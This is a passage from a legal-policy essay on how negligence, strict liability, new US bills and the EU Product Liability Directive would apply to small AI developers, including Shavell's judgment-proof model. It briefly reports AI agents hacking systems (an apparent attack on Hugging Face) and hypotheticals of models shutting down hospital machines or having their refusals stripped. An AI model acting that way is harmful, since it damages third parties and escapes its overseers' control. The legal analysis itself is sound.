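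Weil responds that governments should reward these benefits directly, through grants, tax credits and prizes, and make developers pay for the harm they do. He points out that Congress already spends billions of dollars on such subsidies. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) also recommends combining strict liability with subsidies, in a passage that Ramakrishnan quotes.

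Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not lead the developer to answer the question about medicine doses, because refusing would still save it money, however large the subsidy. The government would have to pay for that specific capability in those specific circumstances. This would take a great deal of expertise, and no legislature is likely to set up such a scheme soon, so he concludes that courts should not act as if one existed.

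This rejoinder is convincing about individual answers, but it does not show that strict liability would do more harm than good. As Weil says, that depends on whether developers can make their models much safer without making them much less useful. Neither author offers a measurement of this. Ramakrishnan thinks liability has probably driven some vaccines from the market, but a vaccine maker cannot adjust its product as easily as an AI developer can add a filter.

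Among small developers, the objection matters most for those who give their models away. The start-up can pass some of its expected damages on to customers, but the university laboratory earns nothing from its release, so even small expected damages would be a reason not to publish, however useful the model was to other researchers.

### The abnormally dangerous activity test

Neither Weil nor Henson proposes strict liability for every injury involving AI. A narrower version would cover only harm from abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to design new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could separate these capabilities from ordinary ones. He gives the example of a model that can attack a power grid by itself, one that can find security flaws in complicated software, and one that can find flaws only in simple programs. The relevant differences are how much harm each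 is likely to do and how good the reasons are for releasing it (some models that help attackers may help defenders even more). A jury would consider both in a negligence case anyway.

For now, a court would have to use the general test for abnormally dangerous activities. Most courts follow the version in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, according to Henson. It lists six factors:

- how high the risk of harm to people, land or property is;
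- how likely it is that the harm will be great;
- whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk;
- how far the activity is from being a matter of common usage;
- whether the activity is inappropriate to the place where it happens;
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

A plaintiff needs more than one of the six factors, but not all of them. Courts usually ask first whether reasonable care would make the activity safe. If it would, they apply negligence without considering the other factors.

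The newer Restatement (Third), which Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability* reproduces, has a simpler test. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be one of common usage. Common usage therefore defeats the claim, whereas the older test treats it as only one factor.

Under the older Restatement, an activity is common if most people, or many people in the community, customarily carry it on. Blasting does not qualify because few people do it, even though builders depend on it. The result for AI would depend on whether the court described the activity as training AI models, which many organisations do, or as releasing models that can design a pathogen, which very few do.

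Ramakrishnan expects the argument for strict liability to weaken as more developers acquire dangerous capabilities. In April 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted that open models from China would match the hacking ability of Anthropic's newest model within 18 months. Thousands of people modifying and sharing such models might make the activity common in the Restatement's sense, though a few dozen developers would not.

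The test is a poor backstop because developers below the coverage thresholds tend to reach a general capability after the largest companies do. A court would be less likely to call the capability uncommon when a small developer copied it two years later than when it was first built by a company already subject to a safety law. Specialised models are an exception, since a small company may be the first to build one.

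Henson would drop the common usage factor for AI. She argues that people cannot have accepted risks they do not know about, and cites a survey in which only 30% of Americans recognised all six everyday uses of AI they were shown. She adds that the older Restatement imposes strict liability when aircraft damage people or property on the ground, although flying is common. Shavell would drop the factor for all activities. He found that no other country limits strict liability in this way, and that the limit shields many common activities from strict liability however dangerous they are.

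Henson would instead have courts consider whether the developer could have foreseen the harm with reasonable care. Strict liability would be more likely to apply if it could not, and negligence would be the better fit if it could. This test would be awkward for catastrophes. AI companies have warned for years that people might use their models to make biological weapons, so that danger is foreseeable, and the test would tend to favour negligence for one of the worst harms a model could cause.

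Courts have also generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous items strictly liable for what buyers do with them. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), for example, the Oregon Supreme Court required the danger to be inherent in the activity, which excluded the misuse of a gun. The doctrine also traditionally covers only injury and property damage. Porcaro, who favours strict liability, acknowledges that courts would have to extend it to cover stolen data or financial loss.

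Strict liability for blasting applies to businesses of any size, from a blaster with one truck to a large mining company. Victims still have to prove that the blasting caused their harm. In *Dyer v. Maine Drilling*, Maine's highest court adopted strict liability for blasting but returned the case to the trial court because the parties still disputed whether the blasting had damaged the plaintiffs' property.

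### Making carelessness easier to prove

Weil argues that strict liability is easier for courts to apply than negligence, because judges don't have to decide what reasonable care requires in a highly technical field. Ramakrishnan accepts that victims may struggle with this question. Many of the experts who could testify for them used to work at AI companies, may still own shares in them, or rely on them for access to models.

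He would solve the problem with the malfunction rule described earlier. The milder version lets the jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction. In the stronger version, the developer loses unless it proves that it took reasonable care. A careful developer can win under either version, so developers still have an incentive to take precautions they could later show to a jury.

The rule also avoids penalising every useful answer that turns out badly. A medical chatbot malfunctions if it invents plainly false information, but not if it suggests a plausible diagnosis that happens to be wrong. In the second case, the patient would need other evidence of carelessness.

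Much depends on how malfunction is defined. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, warns against defining it as any departure from what the manufacturer intended. An airbag's maker intends it to inflate under specific physical conditions, but an AI developer may simply instruct a system not to crash or not to produce harmful content. Every crash or harmful output would then be a malfunction, however good the design. Geistfeld calls the result a "perfection tax" on safety measures.

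He is criticizing strict product liability. The tax would be lighter under Ramakrishnan's rule because the developer could still prove it was careful. Ramakrishnan suggests asking whether the behaviour would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, or whether it violates a clear safety expectation of users or other people. Neither question depends on what the developer intended, so a small developer could not escape the rule by setting no safety goals.

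Removing the need to prove fault could weaken one reason for developers to be careful. Plaintiffs who have to prove carelessness search company records and publicise what they find, and some studies suggest that companies fear harm to their reputation more than having to pay compensation. Ramakrishnan thinks plaintiffs would keep searching anyway, because evidence of bad conduct can increase an award.

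Liability of any kind may also discourage a developer from studying its own model, since the results could become evidence against it. Under negligence, the developer can at least use its research to show that it was careful, whereas under strict liability the research helps only if it prevents harm.

### Different rules for different harms

Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (2026) goes further than Ramakrishnan on physical injuries. It proposes that manufacturers and deployers pay for every such injury arising from the use of their AI systems, regardless of fault. A federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation would pay victims fixed benefits, and they could not sue in tort for the harms it covered.

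Logue sets three conditions for this kind of liability. The AI business must be the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply and will respond to the incentive. Consumers must be unlikely to protect themselves, partly because their health insurers do not charge them more for using risky AI products. The remaining risk must consist of separate, insurable accidents. He excludes financial advice because a market crash hurts many clients at once and no insurer could cover the losses. The same reasoning seems to exclude a pandemic or a cyberattack on a whole country's hospitals, so his scheme is better suited to car crashes and medical errors than to catastrophes.

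Abraham and Sharkey also reject a single rule for all AI. They would assign negligence, product liability, strict liability or a special statute to different uses and types of harm. They acknowledge that courts have moved the other way for centuries, towards more uniform standards of care. Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, likewise points out that an AI treadmill and an AI demolition robot pose very different risks. He would leave potential catastrophes to legislation written for the particular activity. This is sensible in principle, but it gives victims little help until a legislature acts.

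The four developers show how much the choice of rule depends on the accident:

| Developer and harm | Abnormally dangerous activity | Malfunction rule | Enterprise liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up: its model shuts down the wrong hospital machines | Unlikely, because many companies sell similar models | Strong help | Strong help |
| Biology company: a customer uses its model to make a pathogen | Possible, if the court looks past the customer's crime | No help, because the model worked | Doubtful if the pathogen spreads widely |
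| University laboratory: a stranger misuses its free model | Weak if similar models are available | Little help | Doubtful, because the release is free |
| Individual: a poisoner uses the model after its refusals are gone | Weak if many people post such models | Uncertain: the model complied as intended, but a human who knowingly helped could be committing a crime | Doubtful, because the release is free |

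The dead patient's family might prefer the malfunction rule to enterprise liability, even though a claim under that rule is less certain to succeed. A jury could award compensation for their full loss, while Logue's scheme would pay only the scheduled benefits.

His scheme fits the laboratory and the individual badly because it relies on a business to insure against injuries and include the cost in its price, and neither of them charges one. Strict liability would also add little to the case against the individual, whose carelessness is already fairly easy to prove.

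Strict liability could make the most difference for the biology company. Suppose it checks every customer and secures its servers well, but a skilled impostor still gets access and makes a pathogen. The victims would probably lose a negligence case, and the malfunction rule would not help them. The abnormally dangerous activity test fits this company better than the other three because the capability is rare and the potential harm enormous. The main difficulty would be persuading a court that supplying the model was dangerous in itself. If the company had instead used the model in its own laboratory and the pathogen had escaped, there would be no customer to blame, and the victims' claim would be much stronger.

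## Do new liability statutes and bills reach small developers?

A legislature could settle whether AI development is abnormally dangerous by declaring that it is, and some current bills would do so. Others would help victims in smaller ways, and a few would take away claims that victims already have. Several liability proposals use the same compute thresholds as the safety laws, so they would add no new claim against developers below those thresholds.

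### Strict liability above a threshold

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, a model bill for state legislators. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would have to prove only that the model caused it. The harm must include at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths, injuries and property damage can accumulate over twelve months. Injured people could sue, alone or as a class, and so could the state's attorney general.

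A developer counts as a frontier developer only if it has used more than 10^26 operations in a training run. It must also develop, maintain or control a model that works across at least two areas of human thinking and could cause harm on the scale described. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary for legislators, lists start-ups and university researchers among those not covered, but the bill has no exemption for start-ups. A company with no revenue that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would be strictly liable, even though SB 53 imposes few requirements on it.

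The bill explicitly exempts universities unless they are among the model's frontier developers. A university that trained a model above the threshold would apparently not qualify, and one that trained below it would not need the exemption.

The ARCH Act would not make any of the four imaginary developers liable, but it could still help some of their victims. A frontier developer that releases a model's weights would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the model or any derivative model. Suppose the individual in the earlier example removed the refusals from a large company's open-weight model, and a poisoner used the result to kill 150 people. The victims could win damages from the company, which is much more likely to have money, unless it persuaded the court that the harm was unforeseeable.

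The bill would not apply if the poisoner killed 90 people, if the attack came in the sixth year, or if the original model had taken 9 × 10^25 operations to train. The victims would then have only their existing claims, which the bill preserves. The bill would give the large company, but not the person making the derivative, a new reason to consider derivative models before a release.

Rhode Island's S 358, a 2025 bill that did not pass that year, would make developers strictly liable for injuries to people who were not using the model, when the model does something that would be negligent, tortious or criminal if a person did it. This test resembles Ramakrishnan's definition of malfunction, but a developer could not avoid liability by proving it was careful. The bill applies only to "covered" models, so whether it reaches a small developer depends on how the legislature defines that word.

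### Capability as an alternative to compute

A second model bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, could reach smaller companies. It covers anyone who trains an AI model using more than 10^26 operations. It also covers anyone who develops or controls a model that works across two areas of thinking and is capable of causing death, serious injury, severe psychological harm or major disruption of infrastructure without meaningful human control. The start-up's general-purpose model could easily qualify, and the university laboratory's might too.

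The bill would treat these models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Victims would still have to prove a defect, but courts would have to consider how well the developer had tested the model, secured its weights and protected its safeguards against removal. A developer could not blame a later modification if it should have known that releasing the model would make that modification possible. Developers would also have to keep test results and logs for six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer whose records were missing.

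The capability test excludes models designed and deployed for a single, well-defined task in a constrained setting. The biology company would probably argue that protein design is such a task, and it might win even though its model could be the most dangerous of the four.

### Measures with no size test

According to the website Humanoid Liability, California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026 and stops defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It applies to individuals as well as companies. It does not create strict liability, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault. The start-up in the hospital example could not defend itself by saying that the model shut down the machines autonomously, but the patient's family would still have to prove that the start-up had been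 careless.

The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937), introduced by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, goes much further. It defines a developer as any person who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, whether for personal use, for business or for use by others. "Person" includes companies, government bodies and informal groups. All four imaginary developers seem to qualify, including the individual, because the bill counts fine-tuning as part of design.

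Someone harmed by an AI system could win under the act by proving any of the following:

- the developer failed to take reasonable care over the design;
- it failed to take reasonable care over instructions or warnings;
- the system did not live up to an express promise;
- the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when used, or misused, in a foreseeable way.

The claimant must also prove that the failure or defect caused the harm. Under the fourth option, it would not matter how careful the developer had been, but to show that a design was defective, the claimant must usually identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Victims of the biology company's model could find this difficult if the model's ability to design pathogens is inseparable from the ability that drug makers pay for.

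The act would allow claims for financial loss, which many courts now reject. But only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general could sue under it. A hospital that lost a week's income would apparently have no claim of its own, even though the act's headings refer to harm to businesses.

If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, one provision lets the court hold the deployer (whoever used or operated the system) liable to the same extent. The patient's family could then recover from the customer who used the start-up's model on the hospital network. Business customers would therefore have a reason to check a small supplier's finances and safety record before buying. The provision would achieve little when a poisoner runs a free model at home, because the only deployer to hold liable would be the poisoner.

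According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary of the Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act, the act would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even over earlier conduct. The university laboratory could therefore face a claim over weights it had already published. States could keep or adopt stronger protections.

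### Bills about AI agents

The attack on Hugging Face also raised questions about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break in. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not look to the current statute for a charge. Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and AI lawyer, thinks a company can no longer claim ignorance once such attacks have happened several times. That argument is weaker against a small developer whose own agents have never attacked anyone.

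Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the hacking law. The bill would make a developer criminally and civilly liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and failed to install reasonable safeguards (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage through hacking. Neither test, as 葉 describes them, depends on compute or revenue. An individual who strips an agent's safeguards and posts it online looks like an obvious target for liability.

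The bill's test for developers is close to negligence, which is easier to prove than the "reckless design" that Hawley had in mind, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases, but it is less clear whether private victims could. The hacking law already allows some victims to sue, but it excludes claims for negligent software design, and the bill would have to overcome that exclusion.

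Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, proposed giving victims an express right to sue AI developers and deployers under the hacking law (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). Graham (2026) reported on 1 October, in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, that the senators had introduced the bill, but LaCasse wrote the next day that they had announced plans to introduce it.

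Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October, according to the press release carried by Targeted News Service. The Act would make developers responsible for harm done by their AI agents even if they took reasonable care, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). It might fill a gap described by Weil, who said agents could do things that would be crimes for a human "and yet no ...".

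Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Neither Stanciuc nor Wu mentions a size limit. If the final bill has none, the start-up would be liable to the patient's family without any argument over how much testing was reasonable. The draft would be less useful against the biology company, because its model designs proteins on request and does not act as an agent.

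### Europe's new product rules

The EU has already adopted a new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products placed on the market after that date. Products already on sale by then stay under the 1985 directive.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. American courts are still divided on whether software is a product. Under the directive, the manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defect, regardless of fault or company size. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A business that substantially modifies another company's product and then supplies it also counts as a manufacturer.

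Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and they can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data. The directive does not cover pure financial loss, or property or data used only for professional purposes. The old law let countries cap a producer's total liability for identical defective items, at no less than €70 million, and the directive removes that option. This could matter in a catastrophe, but only if the producer's assets exceed the cap that would have applied.

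The directive also helps claimants prove their case. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. It must protect trade secrets and limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate. The court must presume that a product was defective if the defendant refuses to disclose the evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

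If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant can have the court presume a defect or a causal link by showing that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also avoid liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time was not enough to discover the defect, unless the country has removed that defence.

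These rules would help the hospital patient's family considerably if the hospital were in France and the start-up sold its service there. They would not help much against the university laboratory, because the directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The laboratory might have to argue that a model is open source even if its weights are published without the training data and code, but its release would be hard to describe as commercial. The exclusion would probably cover the individual too. However, a company that built the laboratory's model into a paid product would be liable for the model's defects.

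A second EU measure would have covered part of this gap. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, which victims can bring against people with no commercial purpose. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume, in some cases, that a defendant's carelessness caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Someone hurt by a free model must therefore rely on national negligence law, without this help in proving the case.

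| Measure | Who is covered | What the claimant must prove | Who may sue | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | Frontier developers above 10^26 operations | The model caused catastrophic harm | Victims, state attorney general | Model bill |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Developers above 10^26, or with a capable general model | Defect and causation | Claimants under state product law | Model bill |
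| AB 316 (California) | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | Existing requirements; removes one defence | Anyone with an existing claim | In force |
| AI LEAD Act | Any developer; some deployers | Carelessness, broken promise or defect, and causation | Individuals, classes, attorneys general | Introduced 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators of agents | For developers: hacking ability they should have known about, no reasonable safeguards | Attorneys general; private suits unclear | Senate proposal |
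| CLAIM Act | Developers of agents; no size limit reported | Harm by the agent, not carelessness | People harmed | Discussion draft |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers and some other commercial suppliers | Defect, damage and causation, with presumptions | Individuals | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 |

### Proposals to narrow the right to sue

Other bills would create safe harbours, which protect developers that meet certain conditions. Illinois SB 3444, a 2026 bill that OpenAI supported, would shield the developer of a frontier model from liability for critical harms, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, the developer must have published safety and transparency reports and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that had published the reports would therefore not be liable for critical harms caused by ordinary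 carelessness.

The bill defines a frontier model as one that cost more than $100 million in compute, so small developers would stay exposed to negligence suits that the largest companies could escape. But if an individual developer harmed people with a modified version of a shielded company's model, the victims might have no claim against the only party able to pay.

California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers that met their standards. In its original form, the bill would have given certified developers a defence against suits for injury or property damage. The legislature did not pass it that year. Certification has some appeal for developers below the coverage thresholds, because they cannot cite compliance with a safety statute. A start-up might adopt better precautions to earn the protection, but an individual who never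 expects a lawsuit would have no reason to apply. A weak certifier could also leave victims worse off than under negligence law.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, also from 2025, would give developers immunity from some civil suits over AI tools that professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use for their clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish specified information about its model, which a small company could do as easily as a large one. NBC News reports that the immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct, and that the bill excludes other uses such as self-driving vehicles. The act would affect suits over a wrong diagnosis, but it has little bearing on suits over a weapon that someone made using an open model.

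### Pre-emption and the administration's position

Congress could also remove state claims through pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law. Negligence law is mostly made by judges, so whether a ban on state AI laws would abolish negligence claims depends on the ban's wording. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a clause displacing a state "law or regulation" on boat safety did not bar a common-law suit over a propeller. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that a clause displacing state "requirements" for medical devices did bar common-law suits. A savings clause, which expressly preserves existing claims, makes them more likely to survive, but a claim that conflicts with federal law can still be pre-empted.

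The ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the House passed in May 2025 would probably still have allowed ordinary negligence suits, because it exempted generally applicable laws that treated AI like comparable non-AI systems. A strict-liability rule specific to AI, such as Rhode Island's, would have been much more likely to be blocked. The Senate removed the ban from the budget bill by 99 votes to 1.

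Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a later proposal, the Great American AI Act, as a discussion draft in June 2026. It would pre-empt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Office of Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes it as turning leading state rules on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers into national standards, with duties for large frontier developers. Negligence law differs in kind from those rules, but the description does not settle whether negligence suits would survive. If the final text displaced common-law claims against every developer but put safety duties only on large ones, small developers would face neither regulation nor lawsuits.

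The draft has met considerable opposition. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy declined to support it in its current form (*House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft*, 2026). Many observers think it is unlikely to pass the House, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would change state regulation too, but it would impose a federal duty of care on AI developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Stone's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. A victim might then have a federal claim in place of any state claim that Congress removed.

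The Trump administration has spoken in favour of liability but has not proposed a liability law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). President Trump has also said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On 9 October the new federal AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, or face unspecified consequences.

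These statements do not make a negligence suit easier to win. They are also hard to reconcile with the legislative framework of March 2026, in which the White House asked Congress to stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful use of their models. If that ban covered damages as well as fines, it could bar many claims by victims of misuse against open-weight developers.

### Would small developers bear the heaviest burden?

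Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, supports a federal moratorium partly because he expects differing state liability rules to hurt smaller developers most. He also thinks it is too early to rely on tort law while people are still forming norms about AI, and doubts that state judges have the technical expertise to apply it consistently. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked in the Trump White House, likewise worries that courts will set unpredictable standards. His paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier AI* (2025) proposes protecting privately certified developers from some tort claims, much as SB 813 did.

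Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) more broadly predicts that the AI LEAD Act would set back American AI and the economy. The act's definitions lend this some support because they cover any software that uses "algorithmic or computational methods" to help people make decisions, which could include a hobbyist's spreadsheet. A court would be unlikely to find most spreadsheets unreasonably dangerous, but their makers could still have to pay a lawyer to defend them.

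The Institute for Law & AI commentary mentioned earlier argues, in reply to Frazier, that uncertainty is a reason to favour liability, because lawmakers can make developers pay for harm that occurs without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. A developer who thinks the risk is tiny should expect to pay very little. Liability also tends to grow with the harm a company causes, whereas the paperwork for a safety rule may cost a small company almost as much as a large one.

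This is a good answer on damages but a weaker one on legal costs. Suppose that defending a serious negligence suit costs $1 million, even if the defendant wins. The start-up could pay that from its $300 million, but the biology company's twenty employees might lose their jobs over an accident that was not their fault. A rule that makes cases simpler could reduce this cost, but it could also lead to more lawsuits.

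Frazier's objection about timing is more persuasive against new strict-liability statutes than against negligence. Negligence law already applies to AI, and its standard of care can develop as knowledge improves. Waiting for settled norms would in effect suspend claims that people can bring today. Inconsistent verdicts are a problem, but certification or a clear federal standard could reduce them without abolishing the claims.

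Small companies also use AI that others have built. The Future of Life Institute's two model bills describe frontier developers using contracts to shift liability to smaller businesses that can do little to test or fix the model. Both bills would void such terms, and the AI LEAD Act would stop developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in contracts with deployers. A small company that builds on a large company's model might therefore gain more from these bills than it loses.

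The EU directive makes a narrower concession. If a small software company supplies a component to a larger manufacturer, the manufacturer can agree not to reclaim damages from the supplier. Injured people can still sue either company. But such an agreement weakens the supplier's reason to make the component safe, unless the manufacturer insists on checking it.

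## Does the threat of a lawsuit deter a developer that cannot pay?

A new statute can make a small developer easier to sue without increasing the amount it can pay. If a court awards $10 billion against a company with $20 million, the victims will share $20 million at most. A company that knows it could never pay such an award also has less reason to prevent the accident.

### Shavell's model

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how much less. In his model, somebody whose activity might hurt other people spends an amount x on care. An accident happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises, and causes harm L. The best amount of care for society is whatever gives the lowest total of

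x + p(x)L

which is the cost of the care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability, a developer that could pay any award would face the same total and choose the same amount of care. But a developer with assets of A can't lose more than A, so it looks for the lowest total of

x + p(x) · min(L, A)

where min(L, A) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Once the harm exceeds the assets, its size no longer affects the decision. Someone with $30,000, in one of Shavell's illustrations, treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like a liability of $30,000.

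Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and a $1 million safeguard would cut the chance to 0.5%. The safeguard would prevent $50 million of expected harm, far more than it costs. But a developer with $20 million can lose at most $20 million, so the safeguard would reduce its expected loss by only $100,000. The developer would be $900,000 better off without the safeguard.

A strictly liable developer would buy the $1 million safeguard only if it had more than $200 million in assets, because only then would half a percent of its assets exceed the safeguard's cost. This threshold would be the same if the harm were $10 trillion.

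In Shavell's model, people with very few assets take no care under strict liability, and care rises steadily with assets. People with limited assets also take up activities that they ought to avoid. Shavell imagines an electricity company that builds a nuclear power plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses, because it has only $100 million to lose. Similarly, the $20 million developer would gain by releasing its model without the safeguard if it expected to earn more than $200,000, which is 1% of its assets, even though the release would do $100 million of expected harm. The developer would also have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily, since most of the premium would cover losses that it would never have to pay.

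A business with little money often has little capacity to do damage, but this is less true of businesses that sell software. Amir, Chriki and Omer (2024), in *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, describe small companies that sell automated legal advice. These companies can serve thousands of users at low cost, so a systematic error could cause losses far greater than their assets. A model that helps people make pathogens might cause losses on that scale through a single user.

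### The case for negligence near insolvency

Under a negligence rule, a careful developer owes nothing when an accident happens. The $1 million safeguard is clearly reasonable care under Learned Hand's formula, since it costs far less than the $50 million of expected harm it prevents. If courts always recognised this and always found out whether a developer had used the safeguard, buying it would remove the developer's liability completely. Under strict liability, it only halves the chance of having to pay. The developer would therefore buy the safeguard if 1% of its assets came to more than $1 million, which means assets of more than $100 million.

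A negligence rule would therefore deter developers with between $100 million and $200 million, but strict liability would not. Neither rule would deter the developer with $20 million.

Ramakrishnan uses this reasoning to defend negligence. He also argues that under negligence, a company's chief lawyer can tell its leaders that following the best safety practices will give them some protection from ruin. The lawyer can't say this under strict liability, so Ramakrishnan expects lawyers and compliance staff to have less influence over risky decisions. He thinks his malfunction rule would preserve some of the incentive.

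In a footnote, he gives the example of a developer with $5 billion whose model could cause $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose between three safety regimes, or do nothing and leave the risk at 2%. Taking each cost as the total for that regime, the figures work out as follows:

| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining risk | Cost plus expected harm to society | Developer's expected cost under strict liability |
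|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive regime is best for society, but a strictly liable developer would choose the basic one. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive regimes.

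He is right that the developer would adopt the advanced regime if courts required it and enforced the requirement perfectly. Complying would cost the developer $50 million, while the basic regime would cost $60 million including expected damages.

If courts required the comprehensive regime instead, complying would cost the developer $200 million. It would do better to stay with the basic regime, at an expected cost of $60 million, and risk losing everything. Compliance would be cheaper only if the developer had more than $30 billion in assets. More lenient juries would not change this, because expected damages under the basic regime are at most $50 million, and avoiding them would mean spending another $190 million.

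### Would a lower standard produce more care?

In this example, courts get more safety by requiring less care. Ganuza and Gómez (2008) prove a general version of this result in *Realistic Standards*. They conclude that courts should require the ideal level of care only if the defendant has enough to lose that it would take that much care. Otherwise, courts should require the highest level that the defendant would choose over being careless.

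Suppose the $20 million developer could run a $150,000 test that would cut the risk of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.8%. If courts required the $1 million safeguard, the developer would do nothing. If they accepted the test as reasonable care, the developer would run it, because $150,000 is less than the $200,000 in damages it would otherwise expect to pay. The test would reduce expected harm by $20 million.

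Courts now hold poor and rich defendants to the same standard of care. A court that set a lower standard for poor defendants would have to tell a small developer's victims that the developer had been careful enough, even though a richer developer would be liable for the same conduct. This is hard to defend to the victims, but they would have recovered very little from the small developer anyway.

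In *Soft Negligence Standards and the Strategic Choice of Firm Size* (2011), Ganuza and Gómez find that companies that can choose their size tend to choose a larger one when the negligence standard for poor companies is lower, so the lower standard does not encourage them to stay poor.

### Accidents that care would not have prevented

These negligence calculations assume that a careless developer pays whenever its model causes an accident. The law also requires factual causation, meaning that reasonable care would have prevented the harm. The $1 million safeguard only halves the risk, so half of the accidents would have happened even with it.

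Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* shows that negligence loses its advantage if courts can identify those accidents and excuse the developer from paying for them. Skipping the safeguard would then add only half a percentage point to the developer's chance of losing everything, as under strict liability, so the developer would again buy the safeguard only if it had more than $200 million.

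The same correction overturns Ramakrishnan's result for the advanced regime. A developer that stayed with the basic regime would expect to pay $25 million in damages instead of $50 million, for a total cost of $35 million, while the advanced regime would still cost $50 million. *Soft Negligence And Cause In Fact* (Dari-Mattiacci, 2004) raises the same objection to lower standards of care. The $20 million developer would skip even the $150,000 test, because skipping it would add only $40,000 to its expected damages.

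In practice, courts often can't tell which accidents care would have prevented. *The Robustness Case for Proportional Liability* (Stremitzer and Tabbach, 2014) shows that the outcome then depends on how courts handle the doubt. If victims must prove that carelessness more likely than not caused the accident, a developer without a safeguard that exactly halves the risk would owe nothing, because the chance that the missing safeguard caused the accident is only 50%. The developer would then have no financial reason to buy it. If the safeguard cut the risk from 1% to 0.4%, the chance would be 60% and the victims could recover in full.

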